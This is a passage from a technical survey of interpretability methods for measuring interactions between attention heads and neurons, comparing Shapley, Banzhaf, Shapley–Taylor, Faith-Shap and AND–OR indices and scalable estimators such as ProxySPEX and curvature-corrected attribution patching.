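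Absolute averages have their own drawback, because they also keep random errors from canceling. Suppose the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 100 prompts, a unit with a constant effect of 0.2 has a signed average of about 0.2, give or take 0.05, which is easy to tell from zero. Its absolute average is about 0.43, which is hard to distinguish from the average of about 0.40 for a unit with no effect, because the uncertainty in each is about 0.03.

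A signed average shows whether a unit raises or lowers the answer over a set of prompts, and an absolute average shows whether it matters on individual prompts, so the choice depends on the question. Reporting both takes no extra passes and gives the cancellation ratio. If the ratio is high, the researcher can split the prompts by a property, such as which name comes first, and check whether the sign is consistent within each group.

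Neither average reveals a unit that matters on only a few prompts. Kramár and colleagues saw some units that responded to just one name. If such a unit has an effect of 1 on one prompt in twenty and no effect on the others, both averages are 0.05 and the cancellation ratio is 0. Finding it requires looking at the effects on individual prompts.

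## Choosing a measure of interaction

When only two units are scored, the pair has one interaction value. When ten are scored, each pair has 256, one for each combination of clean and ablated states among the other eight units, and these values can differ in size and sign. An interaction index combines them into one number per pair, and most indices also score triplets and larger sets. For a pair of neurons in a three-neuron AND, five well-known indices give 0, ⅓ or ½ because they weight the same measurements differently. Researchers should therefore know how an index weights the measurements before interpreting its scores.

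### Harsanyi dividends

Let δ_S v(T) be the interaction among the units in S when the units in T are clean and all the others are ablated:

$$\delta_S v(T) = \sum_{W \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|W|}\, v(T \cup W)$$

For two units, this is the pairwise interaction. For three, it is how much the interaction of any two changes when the third is restored.

The Harsanyi dividend is this quantity with nothing else restored:

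$$m(S) = \delta_S v(\varnothing) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The dividends are uniquely determined by requiring that, for every set S, v(S) equals the sum of the dividends of all subsets of S, including S itself. In a three-neuron AND, the output is 1 when all three neurons are clean and 0 otherwise, so every single neuron and every pair has a dividend of 0, and the triplet has a dividend of 1. These dividends describe the function exactly, but someone who measured only pairs would find no interaction.

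### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

The other indices also count contexts in which some of the remaining units are clean. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, Grabisch and Roubens (1999) proved that any such index satisfying three axioms is a weighted sum of δ_S v(T) over the contexts T, with weights that depend only on how many units there are in S, in T and in total. The axioms are the linearity, dummy and symmetry conditions that the Shapley value satisfies, extended to sets of units. The extended dummy axiom also requires that a unit with the same effect in every context has no interaction with any other units.

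A further axiom, the recursive axiom, determines the weights. For a pair, it requires the interaction to equal one unit's value when the other is always present, minus its value when the other is absent. If "value" means the Shapley value, the result is the Shapley interaction index:

$$I_{\mathrm{Sh}}(S) = \frac{1}{n-|S|+1} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \binom{n-|S|}{|T|}^{-1} \delta_S v(T)$$

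The Banzhaf value is a unit's average effect over all subsets of the other units, with every subset counted equally. The Shapley value's scores must sum to the total. The Banzhaf value instead satisfies the condition that fusing two units into one gives the fused unit the sum of their scores. Using it in the recursive axiom gives the Banzhaf interaction index:

$$I_{\mathrm{B}}(S) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-|S|}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \delta_S v(T)$$

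In the three-neuron AND, a pair has an interaction of 0 when the third neuron is ablated and 1 when it is clean. Both indices weight these two cases equally, so both give ½. The recursive axiom gives the same answer. When one neuron is always present, the other two form an ordinary AND, and each has a value of ½. Each has a value of 0 when that neuron is always absent, so the interaction is ½ − 0 = ½.

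### Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap

The Shapley interaction scores don't sum to the total effect. In the three-neuron AND, each neuron gets ⅓, each pair ½ and the triplet 1, so the scores sum to 3½ while the total effect is 1. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) object that the scores exaggerate interactions and can give them the wrong sign. They drop the recursive axiom and require the scores to sum to the total effect, v(N) − v(∅).

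Their index has an order *k*, the size of the largest sets it scores. They add an axiom about pure interactions, in which the output changes only when every unit in some set is present. Any smaller set with fewer than *k* units must then get 0, so the scores of single neurons can't absorb an effect that needs several. Together with linearity, dummy, symmetry and the sum condition, this leaves only one index:

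$$I^{k}(S) = \begin{cases} \delta_S v(\varnothing) & |S| < k \\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{n} \displaystyle\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1} \delta_S v(T) & |S| = k \end{cases}$$

At order one, the Shapley-Taylor interaction index is the Shapley value, and at order *n* it is the set of dividends. At order two, a neuron's score is its effect when restored alone. To score a pair, we restore the neurons in random order, measure the pair's interaction when only the neurons that came before both members are restored, and average over all orders. In the three-neuron AND, this interaction is 1 if the third neuron came first and 0 otherwise. The third neuron comes first in a third of the orders, so each pair gets ⅓ and each neuron gets 0.

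Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar approach the problem as prediction in *Faith-Shap* (2022). They look for scores E, for sets of up to ℓ units, whose sums come as close as possible to the true values of v:

$$\min_{E} \sum_{\varnothing \ne S \subsetneq N} \mu(S) \Big( v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le \ell} E(T) \Big)^{2}, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

Faith-Shap's fit has to be exact when every unit is ablated and when every unit is clean. It is the only index defined by a best fit that satisfies the linearity, symmetry, dummy and sum conditions.

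For the three-neuron AND at order two, suppose each neuron has score *a* and each pair has score *b*. The scores must sum to 1, so 3*a* + 3*b* = 1 and *a* + *b* = ⅓. The fitted output is *a* with one neuron clean and 2*a* + *b*, or *a* + ⅓, with two. Both should be 0, and the weights for one and two clean neurons are equal, so the best compromise is *a* = −1/6 and *b* = ½. The formula then predicts −1/6 for one clean neuron, +1/6 for two and 1 for three.

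The negative score is a correction that keeps the pair scores from predicting too large an output when only two neurons are clean. It doesn't mean that any neuron lowers the output. Using the Shapley–Taylor scores as predictions gives 0, ⅓ and 1, with twice the squared error.

| Index | What a pair's score measures | Each neuron | Each pair | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | What the pair adds to the baseline run beyond its members' separate effects | 0 | 0 | 1 |
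| Shapley interaction | How much one unit's Shapley value depends on the other | ⅓ | ½ | 1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | The average interaction when each other unit is equally likely to be clean or ablated | ¼ | ½ | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order two | The pair's share of the total effect | 0 | ⅓ | not scored |
| Faith-Shap, order two | The pair's coefficient in the best prediction from single units and pairs | −1/6 | ½ | not scored |

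### The same pair among ten units

Three of these indices give ½ only because the example is so small. With ten units, a pair's score is a weighted average of interactions in contexts where between zero and eight of the other units are clean, and the weights differ widely:

| Index | Weight with none of the other eight clean | With four clean | With all eight clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 1 | 0 | 0 |
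| Shapley interaction | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.004 | 0.273 | 0.004 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order two | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0.022 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 0.055 | 0.152 | 0.055 |

In a ten-neuron AND, a pair interacts only when the other eight neurons are clean, so its score is the number in the last column. The Shapley interaction index and the Banzhaf index agreed for three neurons, but here they give 0.111 and 0.004. In a ten-neuron OR, a pair interacts only when the other eight neurons are ablated, so its score is minus the number in the "none" column. Shapley–Taylor gives −0.200 for the OR and 0.022 for the AND, so a researcher who ranks pairs by Shapley–Taylor will find redundancy much more easily than large ANDs.

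Banzhaf scores almost entirely reflect interactions in networks with about half their units ablated. A model missing half its heads may produce output far from anything it produces on real text, so interactions measured there may be poor evidence about the intact model. The joint-ablation test, which measures the interaction between two neurons with everything else clean, is the right test for how they interact in the working model. None of the five indices gives that context much weight when there are many units.

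### What one number per pair hides

The usual reading, which *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) gives as a rough rule, is that a positive index means AND-like behaviour and a negative one means OR-like behaviour. But a pair can be AND-like in one context and OR-like in another. Consider a majority vote, in which the output is 1 if at least two of three early neurons are active. Two late neurons can compute it:

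$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2)$$

When the third early neuron is ablated, the other two form an AND, with an interaction of +1. When it is clean, they form an OR, with an interaction of −1. The Shapley, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap scores for every pair are therefore 0. Faith-Shap also gives each neuron ⅓, as it would for an additive network in which each neuron adds ⅓. Shapley–Taylor of order two gives each neuron 0 and each pair ⅓, the same as for the three-neuron AND. Only the dividends, which are +1 for each pair and −2 for the triplet, identify the function.

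Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a signed number per pair is the wrong kind of output. Their proof uses a network that computes whether an odd number of three binary inputs are 1. If the researcher fills in any missing input at random, the expected output stays at ½ until all three inputs are known, then moves to 0 or 1. This is a three-way AND with an effect of −½ or +½, depending on the input.

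The Shapley interaction index gives each pair −¼ or +¼. At order two, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair a score of size 1/6 and Faith-Shap gives one of size ¼, both with the same sign as the triplet's effect. At order three, both indices give each pair 0 and the triplet its own score of −½ or +½, so they don't erase the effect, as Aghilar and colleagues say they do. The theorem shows the danger of reporting only pairs when the interaction involves three units, but not that the two indices miss such interactions.

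Their alternative keeps the extremes instead of an average. They measure a loss, which falls as the model's answer improves, and define a unit's gain as the reduction in loss when it is restored. If π is the gain with all other scored units ablated, and the minimum and maximum are over all contexts, each unit gets three numbers:

$$U = \min(\text{gain}), \qquad R = \pi - \min(\text{gain}), \qquad S = \max(\text{gain}) - \pi$$

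They call these uniqueness, redundancy and synergy, and the three sum to the maximum gain. For a pair, with $I_{ij}(C)$ the interaction in context C measured as a reduction in loss, they report two numbers:

$$S_{ij} = \max_C \max\big(0,\, I_{ij}(C)\big), \qquad R_{ij} = \max_C \max\big(0,\, -I_{ij}(C)\big)$$

Every pair in the majority vote gets a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 1, so the two scores can no longer offset each other.

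### Ten heads in GPT-2

Aghilar and colleagues tested this on the IOI task with ten GPT-2 heads: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and one head each of the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token types. They used mean ablation and the logit difference, and ran all 1,024 combinations of clean and ablated heads on five sets of prompts. That gives 45 pairs with 256 contexts each. Here are the averages they report by type of head:

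| Heads in the pair | Number of pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The strongest synergy is between the induction head and the S-inhibition heads, averaging 0.383 over the induction head's four pairs. This agrees with the negative joint-ablation differences that other researchers found for such pairs. But the S-inhibition heads take the induction head's output as input, and a serial chain can look like an AND, so the synergy may mean only that one head passes information to the other. The redundancy between the duplicate-token and induction heads also makes sense, since both detect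 the repeated name.

The name movers are the best reason to report synergy and redundancy as separate numbers, because their pairs show, on average, substantial synergy in some contexts and substantial redundancy in others. In a single signed average, the two would partly cancel. In one passage, Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs of heads of the same type as mainly redundant, but their figures show more synergy than redundancy for both name movers and S-inhibition heads.

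The scores for single heads are harder to interpret. Head 6 in layer 9, a name mover, raises the logit difference by 0.153 when restored alone and lowers it by 1.214 in its worst context, so its "redundancy" is 1.368. If other heads only duplicated its work, restoring it would have no effect in the worst case, and its redundancy could be at most 0.153. The rest of the score comes from the head lowering the logit difference in some contexts, which is closer to the XOR case than the OR case. The effect of head 0 in layer 10 also changes sign, from lowering the logit difference by 0.235 when the head is restored alone to raising it by 0.783 in its best context. Patching the head in only one context would miss this change.

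The maximum interaction over 256 contexts can come from a single unusual combination of ablated heads, and random error biases it upwards. We would rather see the average interaction, its range and the context in which each extreme occurs, all of which researchers already have if they have run every combination.

### Measuring interactions against a distribution

Every index so far compares the clean run with a baseline, even if the baseline is an average over many replacement values. MacLeod and colleagues compare a pair's interaction on one prompt with its usual interaction. Let *f* be the output as a function of two activations, which are x₀ and y₀ on the prompt in question. Their interaction term is

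$$\omega = f(x_0,y_0) - \mathbb{E}_Y f(x_0,y) - \mathbb{E}_X f(x,y_0) + 2\,\mathbb{E}_X\mathbb{E}_Y f - \mathbb{E}_{X,Y} f$$

The subscripts show which activations come from other prompts. $\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}$ takes both from the same prompt, so it preserves any tendency for them to rise and fall together, and $\mathbb{E}_X\mathbb{E}_Y$ takes them from different prompts. MacLeod and colleagues call ω the generalised Wick product. They also define an average interaction, the generalised cumulant product:

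$$K_f = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y} f - \mathbb{E}_X\mathbb{E}_Y f$$

If v(S) is the average output when the units outside S take values from separately chosen prompts, then the pair's Harsanyi dividend on this prompt is $\omega + K_f$, and its average over all prompts is $K_f$. So ω is how much the pair's interaction on this prompt exceeds its average.

For a product of two activations, $K_f$ is their covariance, and

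$$\omega = (x_0 - \mu_X)(y_0 - \mu_Y) - \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

In the first section's example, the network multiplies two activations that were both 3 on the prompt and 2 on average, which gave an interaction of 1 under mean ablation. If their covariance is also 1, ω is 0, because the activations deviate from their averages together no more than usual. If they normally move in opposite directions, with a covariance of −1, ω is 2, even though the network still multiplies them in the same way.

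Both decompositions are exact. The average output equals $K_f$ plus the average output when the two activations are drawn separately. The output on one prompt equals ω plus a term for each activation and a term for the overall average. With more than two units, there are also terms for triplets and larger groups.

With these terms, MacLeod and colleagues want to detect when a model in use starts to behave in a way that it didn't on the data its developers checked. They argue that a new interaction between components would be a qualitative change, while slightly higher or lower scores for single components might be harmless. Subtracting the usual interaction is right for that purpose, but when explaining how a model answered one prompt, it could hide an interaction that the answer depends on, simply because the interaction occurs on most prompts.

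### AND–OR interactions and the dispute over faithfulness

Dividends describe an AND with one number, but an OR among ten units needs 1,023 of them, with alternating signs. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University therefore uses two kinds of interaction, usually with words or image patches as the units. In Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, the output splits into two parts:

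$$v_{\mathrm{and}}(T) = \tfrac12 v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\mathrm{or}}(T) = \tfrac12 v(T) - \gamma_T$$

The AND interactions are the dividends of the AND part. The OR interactions come from the other part:

$$I_{\mathrm{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\mathrm{or}}(N \setminus T)$$

This is the same inclusion and exclusion as in the cross-interaction xINT, which starts from the clean run and removes units. An OR among ten units now needs only one number. A fitting procedure chooses a γ value for each subset to make as many interactions as possible close to zero. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes this objective as similar to LASSO, a standard method that penalises the total size of the coefficients.

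Cheng and colleagues claim that their interactions are faithful to the network because they reproduce its output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input, and because only a few of them are sizeable. In small image classifiers, they found about 22 sizeable interactions per handwritten digit and 46 per CIFAR-10 photograph. *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* (2025) goes further and describes the resulting logical model as capturing the network's complete inference logic.

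The exact match can't support that claim, because it follows from algebra alone and would hold even if v were a table of random numbers. It also holds for almost any choice of γ, so one network has infinitely many AND–OR descriptions that match equally well. The sparsest is the shortest of these, but it may not describe how the network works. In the earlier OR circuit, two late neurons computed ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1). The dividends 1, 1 and −1 correspond to the sum and the correction those neurons compute. The single OR interaction is shorter but describes only the result.

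Sparsity is better evidence, since a network could lack it. The group has proved sparsity under three conditions on how smoothly the output changes as parts of the input are masked. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are hard to check in a real network, and that the proof doesn't cover AND and OR interactions extracted together.

The measured sparsity also depends on how much the procedure treats as noise. A ten-unit interaction adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so small errors can build up. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) describes removing noise before counting interactions. For intermediate layers, Cheng and colleagues allow each output to be corrected by up to 4 per cent of the total effect. In the worst case, these corrections could change a ten-unit interaction by 41 times the total effect.

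Members of the group have also expressed doubts. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, wrote that there was no solid guarantee that these interactions were meaningful concepts. They then tested the interactions and reported that they were sparse, recurred across inputs and models, and helped to separate classes. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) acknowledges that AND–OR interactions are only one possible representation and are not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

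We think that last position is about right. A short list of interactions that recurs across models is a useful summary of how outputs depend on inputs. But a researcher still has to intervene on particular neurons to show that they carry out one of those interactions.

### The value function determines the meaning

An index is calculated from v, so it can only reflect what v measures. Suppose the output copies x₁, and a second unit x₂ always has the same value as x₁ but doesn't affect the output. Both are 1 on this prompt and equally likely to be 0 or 1 in general. If the researcher replaces missing values independently of the kept ones, keeping only x₂ gives an average output of ½, the same as keeping neither, and the interaction is 0. If the researcher replaces missing values with ones consistent with those kept, keeping x₂ determines x₁, so the output is 1 and the interaction becomes −½,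 which indicates redundancy between x₁ and x₂ even though the network doesn't use x₂.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) makes this point about Shapley–Taylor in general. Whether the index gives zero to a variable that the function doesn't use depends on which of these two replacement rules defines v.

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, goes further from the network's output and computes dividends without ablating anything. The study ran GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama on 500 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and recorded where each head attended most strongly. The value of a group of heads is the joint entropy H of these records, which measures how varied they are. For two heads, the reported dividend is their mutual information:

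$$\Delta(\{i,j\}) = H_i + H_j - H_{ij}$$

Mutual information measures how much one head's attention reveals about the other's, not how either head affects the answer. It can be high even when later layers ignore both heads, and it can be zero when the two heads form an AND.

Bouchaffra's pair dividends also have the opposite sign from the ordinary dividend formula, which with entropy as the value would give $H_{ij} - H_i - H_j$, the negative of the mutual information. A positive pair dividend in Bouchaffra therefore means that the heads overlap, while a positive dividend computed from interventions means that their joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

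Every triplet that Bouchaffra measured had a negative dividend. The paper interprets this as redundancy among three heads, but the sample size may be a simpler explanation. With 500 examples, no measured entropy can exceed ln 500, or 6.215, and a head reaches this limit if its record is different on every example. If every head is at the limit, every group of heads is too, so each pair has a dividend of 6.215 and each triplet has a dividend of −6.215, even if the heads are unrelated. Almost all the pair dividends in BERT's first layer are 6.215.

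GPT-2 fits the same pattern. Head 1 in its first layer has lower entropy than the others, and the smallest pair dividends in that layer are about 5.4. If the other heads are at the limit, the score for any triplet that includes head 1 should be the negative of head 1's entropy. The reported value for heads 0, 1 and 2 is −5.403. Using many more examples, or shuffling the records so that the heads are unrelated, would show whether any real redundancy remains.

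Bouchaffra also used the entropies to decide which heads to remove from GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20 per cent raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for removing heads at random. Random removal sometimes did better when less than about 12 per cent of heads were removed. These interventions suggest that the score is somewhat useful for making a model smaller. But the score uses only single heads and pairs, so its success is not evidence about triplets.

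## Estimating interactions among thousands of neurons

With ten heads, a researcher can run all 1,024 combinations of clean and ablated heads and calculate any interaction index exactly. Each extra head doubles the number of combinations. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an exact index would need 2¹⁴⁴ values of v, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

Testing only pairs, with all other units left clean, takes far fewer runs. The joint-ablation test needs one clean run, one run per unit and one run per pair. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so testing them all takes 10,441 forward passes per prompt. But Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons (32 layers of 14,336), which make about 105 billion pairs. Testing them all on one prompt would take more than three years at a thousand passes a second. The model also has about 16 quadrillion triplets.

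Every cheaper method relies on some assumption about which interactions exist or how large they are, and can miss interactions that break the assumption.

### Random subsets

One way to save passes is to ablate many units at once and work out afterwards which of them mattered. Kramár and colleagues use this approach, which they call subsampling, to estimate the effects of single units:

1. Pick a pair of prompts at random, and select each unit with probability *p*.
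2. Noise all the selected units in one forward pass and record the change in the output.
3. Repeat this *m* times.
4. For each unit, take the average change in the runs that noised it and subtract the average change in the runs that left it clean.

The same *m* runs give an estimate for every unit. The method assumes that noising a set of units changes the output by roughly the sum of their separate effects. If units interact only in pairs, the expected estimate for unit *n* is

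$$\mathbb{E}[\hat I(n)] = I(n) + p \sum_{n' \ne n} \sigma_{nn'}$$

where I(n) is the effect of noising *n* alone and σ is its interaction with each other unit. For an OR pair, noising either unit alone does nothing and noising both lowers the output by 1, so σ is −1 and each unit's estimate is −*p*. A small *p* keeps the bias low but makes the redundant pair almost invisible. With *p* = ½ the estimate is −½, which is the unit's Banzhaf value with the sign reversed because noising removes the unit.

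This bias could be used to measure a unit's interactions. If we run the procedure at two values of *p* and divide the change in the unit's estimate by the change in *p*, we get the sum of its interactions, although interactions of opposite sign cancel. Kramár and colleagues don't use the estimator this way.

The same runs can also estimate the interaction of any pair, by comparing the runs that noised both units, only one, or neither, but random error would hide the smaller interactions. With *p* = ½, the standard error of each estimate is about 4*s*/√*m*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the output across runs, so ten thousand runs give a standard error of 0.04*s*. To avoid false positives among 105 billion pairs, we would need to ignore estimates within about seven standard errors of zero, which means ignoring any below 0.28*s* in size. Noising half of a model's neurons would probably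 also destroy the behaviour under study. With *p* = 0.01 the model stays closer to normal, but only one run in 10,000 noises both members of a given pair.

Kramár and colleagues also use random subsets to bound the effects that a screening could have missed. They set aside the units that attribution patching ranks highest, noise random subsets of the rest, and test whether any remaining unit could have an effect as large as some threshold. The lowest threshold they can rule out, at a chosen level of confidence, is an upper bound on the largest missed effect. The test assumes roughly unbiased, normally distributed data, as additivity predicts. The bound also covers only single-unit effects. If two neurons are redundant, noising either one alone has no effect, so both satisfy any bound even if noising them together would remove the behaviour.

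Another of their methods noises fixed blocks of units and then tests the members of the blocks with the largest effects. A block that contains both members of a redundant pair will have a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. But in a random division of Llama's neurons into blocks of 100, a given pair has about a 1 in 4,600 chance of sharing a block. Attribution patching needed less computation than any of these methods to find the units with the largest single effects.

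### Sampling and fitting an index

A researcher can estimate an interaction index from a sample of contexts, just as they can estimate Shapley values from a sample of random orders. For Shapley values, one complete order takes *n* forward passes and gives one measurement per unit. The study that scored 17,216 filters of an image classifier would therefore need 17,216 evaluations of the network's accuracy for one order. For Llama's neurons, one order takes 458,752 passes per prompt and gives only single-unit scores.

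For interactions, the number of scores is also a problem. SHAP-IQ is a framework for estimating several of the indices in the last section. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP-IQ handles about 20 units at most, because it and similar methods list every possible interaction up to the chosen size.

Regression has the same difficulty. Faith-Shap is defined as a best fit, so a researcher can estimate it by regression on a random sample of subsets. But ordinary least squares needs at least as many runs as coefficients. At order two, that means at least 10,440 runs for GPT-2 small's heads and over 105 billion for Llama's neurons. Fewer runs are enough only if most of the coefficients are close to zero.

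### Searching for a few large interactions

Butler and colleagues assume that a small number of interactions determine most of the output. They describe these interactions with a Fourier transform, which gives one coefficient to each set of units T:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

The coefficient is large if the output tends to depend on whether the number of clean units in T is odd or even. Multiplying it by (−2)^|T| gives the Banzhaf interaction index.

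An earlier method, SPEX, finds the large coefficients with an algorithm designed for sparse Fourier transforms, and works with up to about 1,000 features. For 100 features and interactions of up to five, it needs about 20,000 forward passes, although there are 75 million sets of exactly five. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many passes as SPEX for equally accurate predictions. It has four steps:

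1. Choose random subsets of the units, ablate everything else, and record the output for each subset.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a standard machine-learning model made of many small decision trees, to predict the output from the list of clean units.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, which is possible exactly and requires no more runs of the network, and keep the largest.
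4. If it improves predictions on held-out data, refit the coefficients that remain to the recorded outputs.

The method works best when interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a large set has a sizeable coefficient, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. The two-unit cases show what this condition allows:

| Function | F({1}) | F({2}) | F({1, 2}) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −¼ | −¼ | +¼ |
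| OR | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | −½ |

An AND satisfies the condition even though neither unit has an effect alone, because the other unit is clean in half of the random subsets. XOR violates the condition. A decision tree splits on one unit at a time, and splitting on either XOR unit alone doesn't improve its predictions, so it would choose them only by chance. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do worse on sparse functions without a hierarchy. Large ANDs are also hard to find. In an AND of ten units, every coefficient has magnitude 1/1,024, and a random subset leaves all ten clean about once in 1,024 runs.

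To test whether interactions are hierarchical, Butler and colleagues took the sets with the largest coefficients on 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They removed one member at a time from each set, and more than 80 per cent of the time the smaller set also had one of the largest coefficients. However, the units were words and image patches, so the result doesn't show that neurons behave the same way.

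They also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taking the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers at a time. They ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. After fitting the interactions, they used them to choose which heads to remove. The pruned models were more accurate on test questions than models pruned using a linear fit with one coefficient per head, and more accurate than the best of 5,000 random choices. The interactions therefore contain information about groups of heads that additive scores miss.

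Butler and colleagues found that interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the variation in deeper layers. In small transformers, however, Khemais found that interactions between layers were larger than those within them. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Butler and colleagues looked only at groups of three neighbouring layers and so couldn't detect interactions between distant ones. They also measured accuracy, which can create interactions between heads even when their effects on the logits are additive.

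Tests of ProxySPEX on words and image patches used up to 8*n* log₂ *n* runs. By the same rule, 1,000 neurons would need about 80,000 runs, and all of Llama's neurons would need about 69 million, each with half of the model ablated. ProxySPEX is therefore practical for a short list of neurons, but another method would have to choose the list.

### Correcting single-unit estimates with curvature

Zhang and Wang use the curvature term in their reliability score to correct attribution patching as well as to flag doubtful estimates. With $\hat\Delta$ as the original estimate, δ as the change in the unit's activation and H as the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate is

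$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

For an output of x², ablating x from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1. The gradient estimate is −2 and the curvature term is +1, so the corrected estimate is −1, which matches the true change exactly. Calculating the curvature term doesn't require the whole matrix H, because differentiating the gradient's dot product with δ gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ directly.

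The correction can overshoot if the change in activation is large. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into K equal steps and apply the corrected estimate at each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². They compared the estimates with exact patching on the five heads with the largest true effects, and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

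| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |

The correction works well on IOI in Llama but hardly helps with factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error because the change in activation is too large for a quadratic estimate.

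Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has a true effect of 0.765 on the IOI task, the 7th largest, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. Adding the curvature term of 0.230 raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, but recovers less than half of the missing effect. The head's reliability score is 0.230/0.174 = 1.32, which correctly flags the original estimate as doubtful. Zhang and Wang label this a duplicate-token head, but they swap the usual roles of two other heads in the circuit, so the label needs checking.

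The reliability score misses few bad estimates but raises many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that wrong. Zhang and Wang report that this threshold flags 40 per cent of the units in one analysis of the model and 7 per cent in another, so it is hard to predict how many corrections a study will need.

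For neurons, the correction helped most when the patch came before the activation function, where it reduced the error by 56 to 67 per cent. When the patch was applied to the neuron's output, the median error of attribution patching was already only 4 to 6 per cent, and the correction reduced it by 2 to 7 per cent. Most of the uncertainty about neurons therefore concerns their interactions rather than their single effects.

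### Curvature between two units

The corrected estimate still describes one unit at a time. In the product x₁·x₂, neither unit has any curvature of its own, so the correction leaves both ablation scores at 1. The interaction comes from the second derivative with respect to both units, which is an off-diagonal term of the full Hessian:

$$I_{ij} \approx \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\, \delta_j$$

This gives +1 for x₁·x₂ and −1 for x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, which are the correct values for AND and OR. Each pair of units has one such term, and Zhang and Wang say that the number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure them all grows with the square of the number of units.

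Only *n* products should be needed to cover all the pairs, because multiplying the full Hessian by a vector that contains only unit *i*'s change gives that unit's interaction terms with every other unit at once. For Llama's neurons, this would take about as much compute as 2.3 million forward passes per prompt, counting a backward pass as two forward passes. That is still a lot, but tens of thousands of times less than ablating each pair.

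One weakness of the estimate is that curvature describes only the area around the clean activations. Suppose a late neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1) and both inputs are 1. The neuron computes the AND of its inputs, but it is on a straight part of its curve, so the second derivative is 0 and the estimated interaction is 0 instead of 1.

The second weakness concerns units in different layers. The Hessian describes the effect of adding a change to each unit and letting later units recompute, whereas ordinary ablation overwrites the later unit. If a late neuron copies an early one, all the steps are linear, so the Hessian gives an interaction of 0, but the joint-ablation difference is −1. Comparing the two could help distinguish a chain from an AND, although a threshold can also make the Hessian estimate zero.

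Integrated Hessians, a method designed for interactions between features, averages the second derivatives along the path from the baseline to the clean activations, so it can detect a bend that the path crosses. For a smoothed version of the ReLU example, it gives the pair about 0.17 in each order, or 0.35 in total. But its scores aren't on the same scale as the pairwise interaction. For x₁·x₂, it gives the pair ¼ in each order and assigns the other half of the effect to the single units. Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than their method at estimating single-unit effects, which they attribute to its different purpose.

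They also describe a shortcut that corrects all the units with a single Hessian-vector product. If they put every unit's change into one vector δ, as the description suggests, unit *i*'s correction would be

$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top (H\delta)_i = \tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{j \ne i} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

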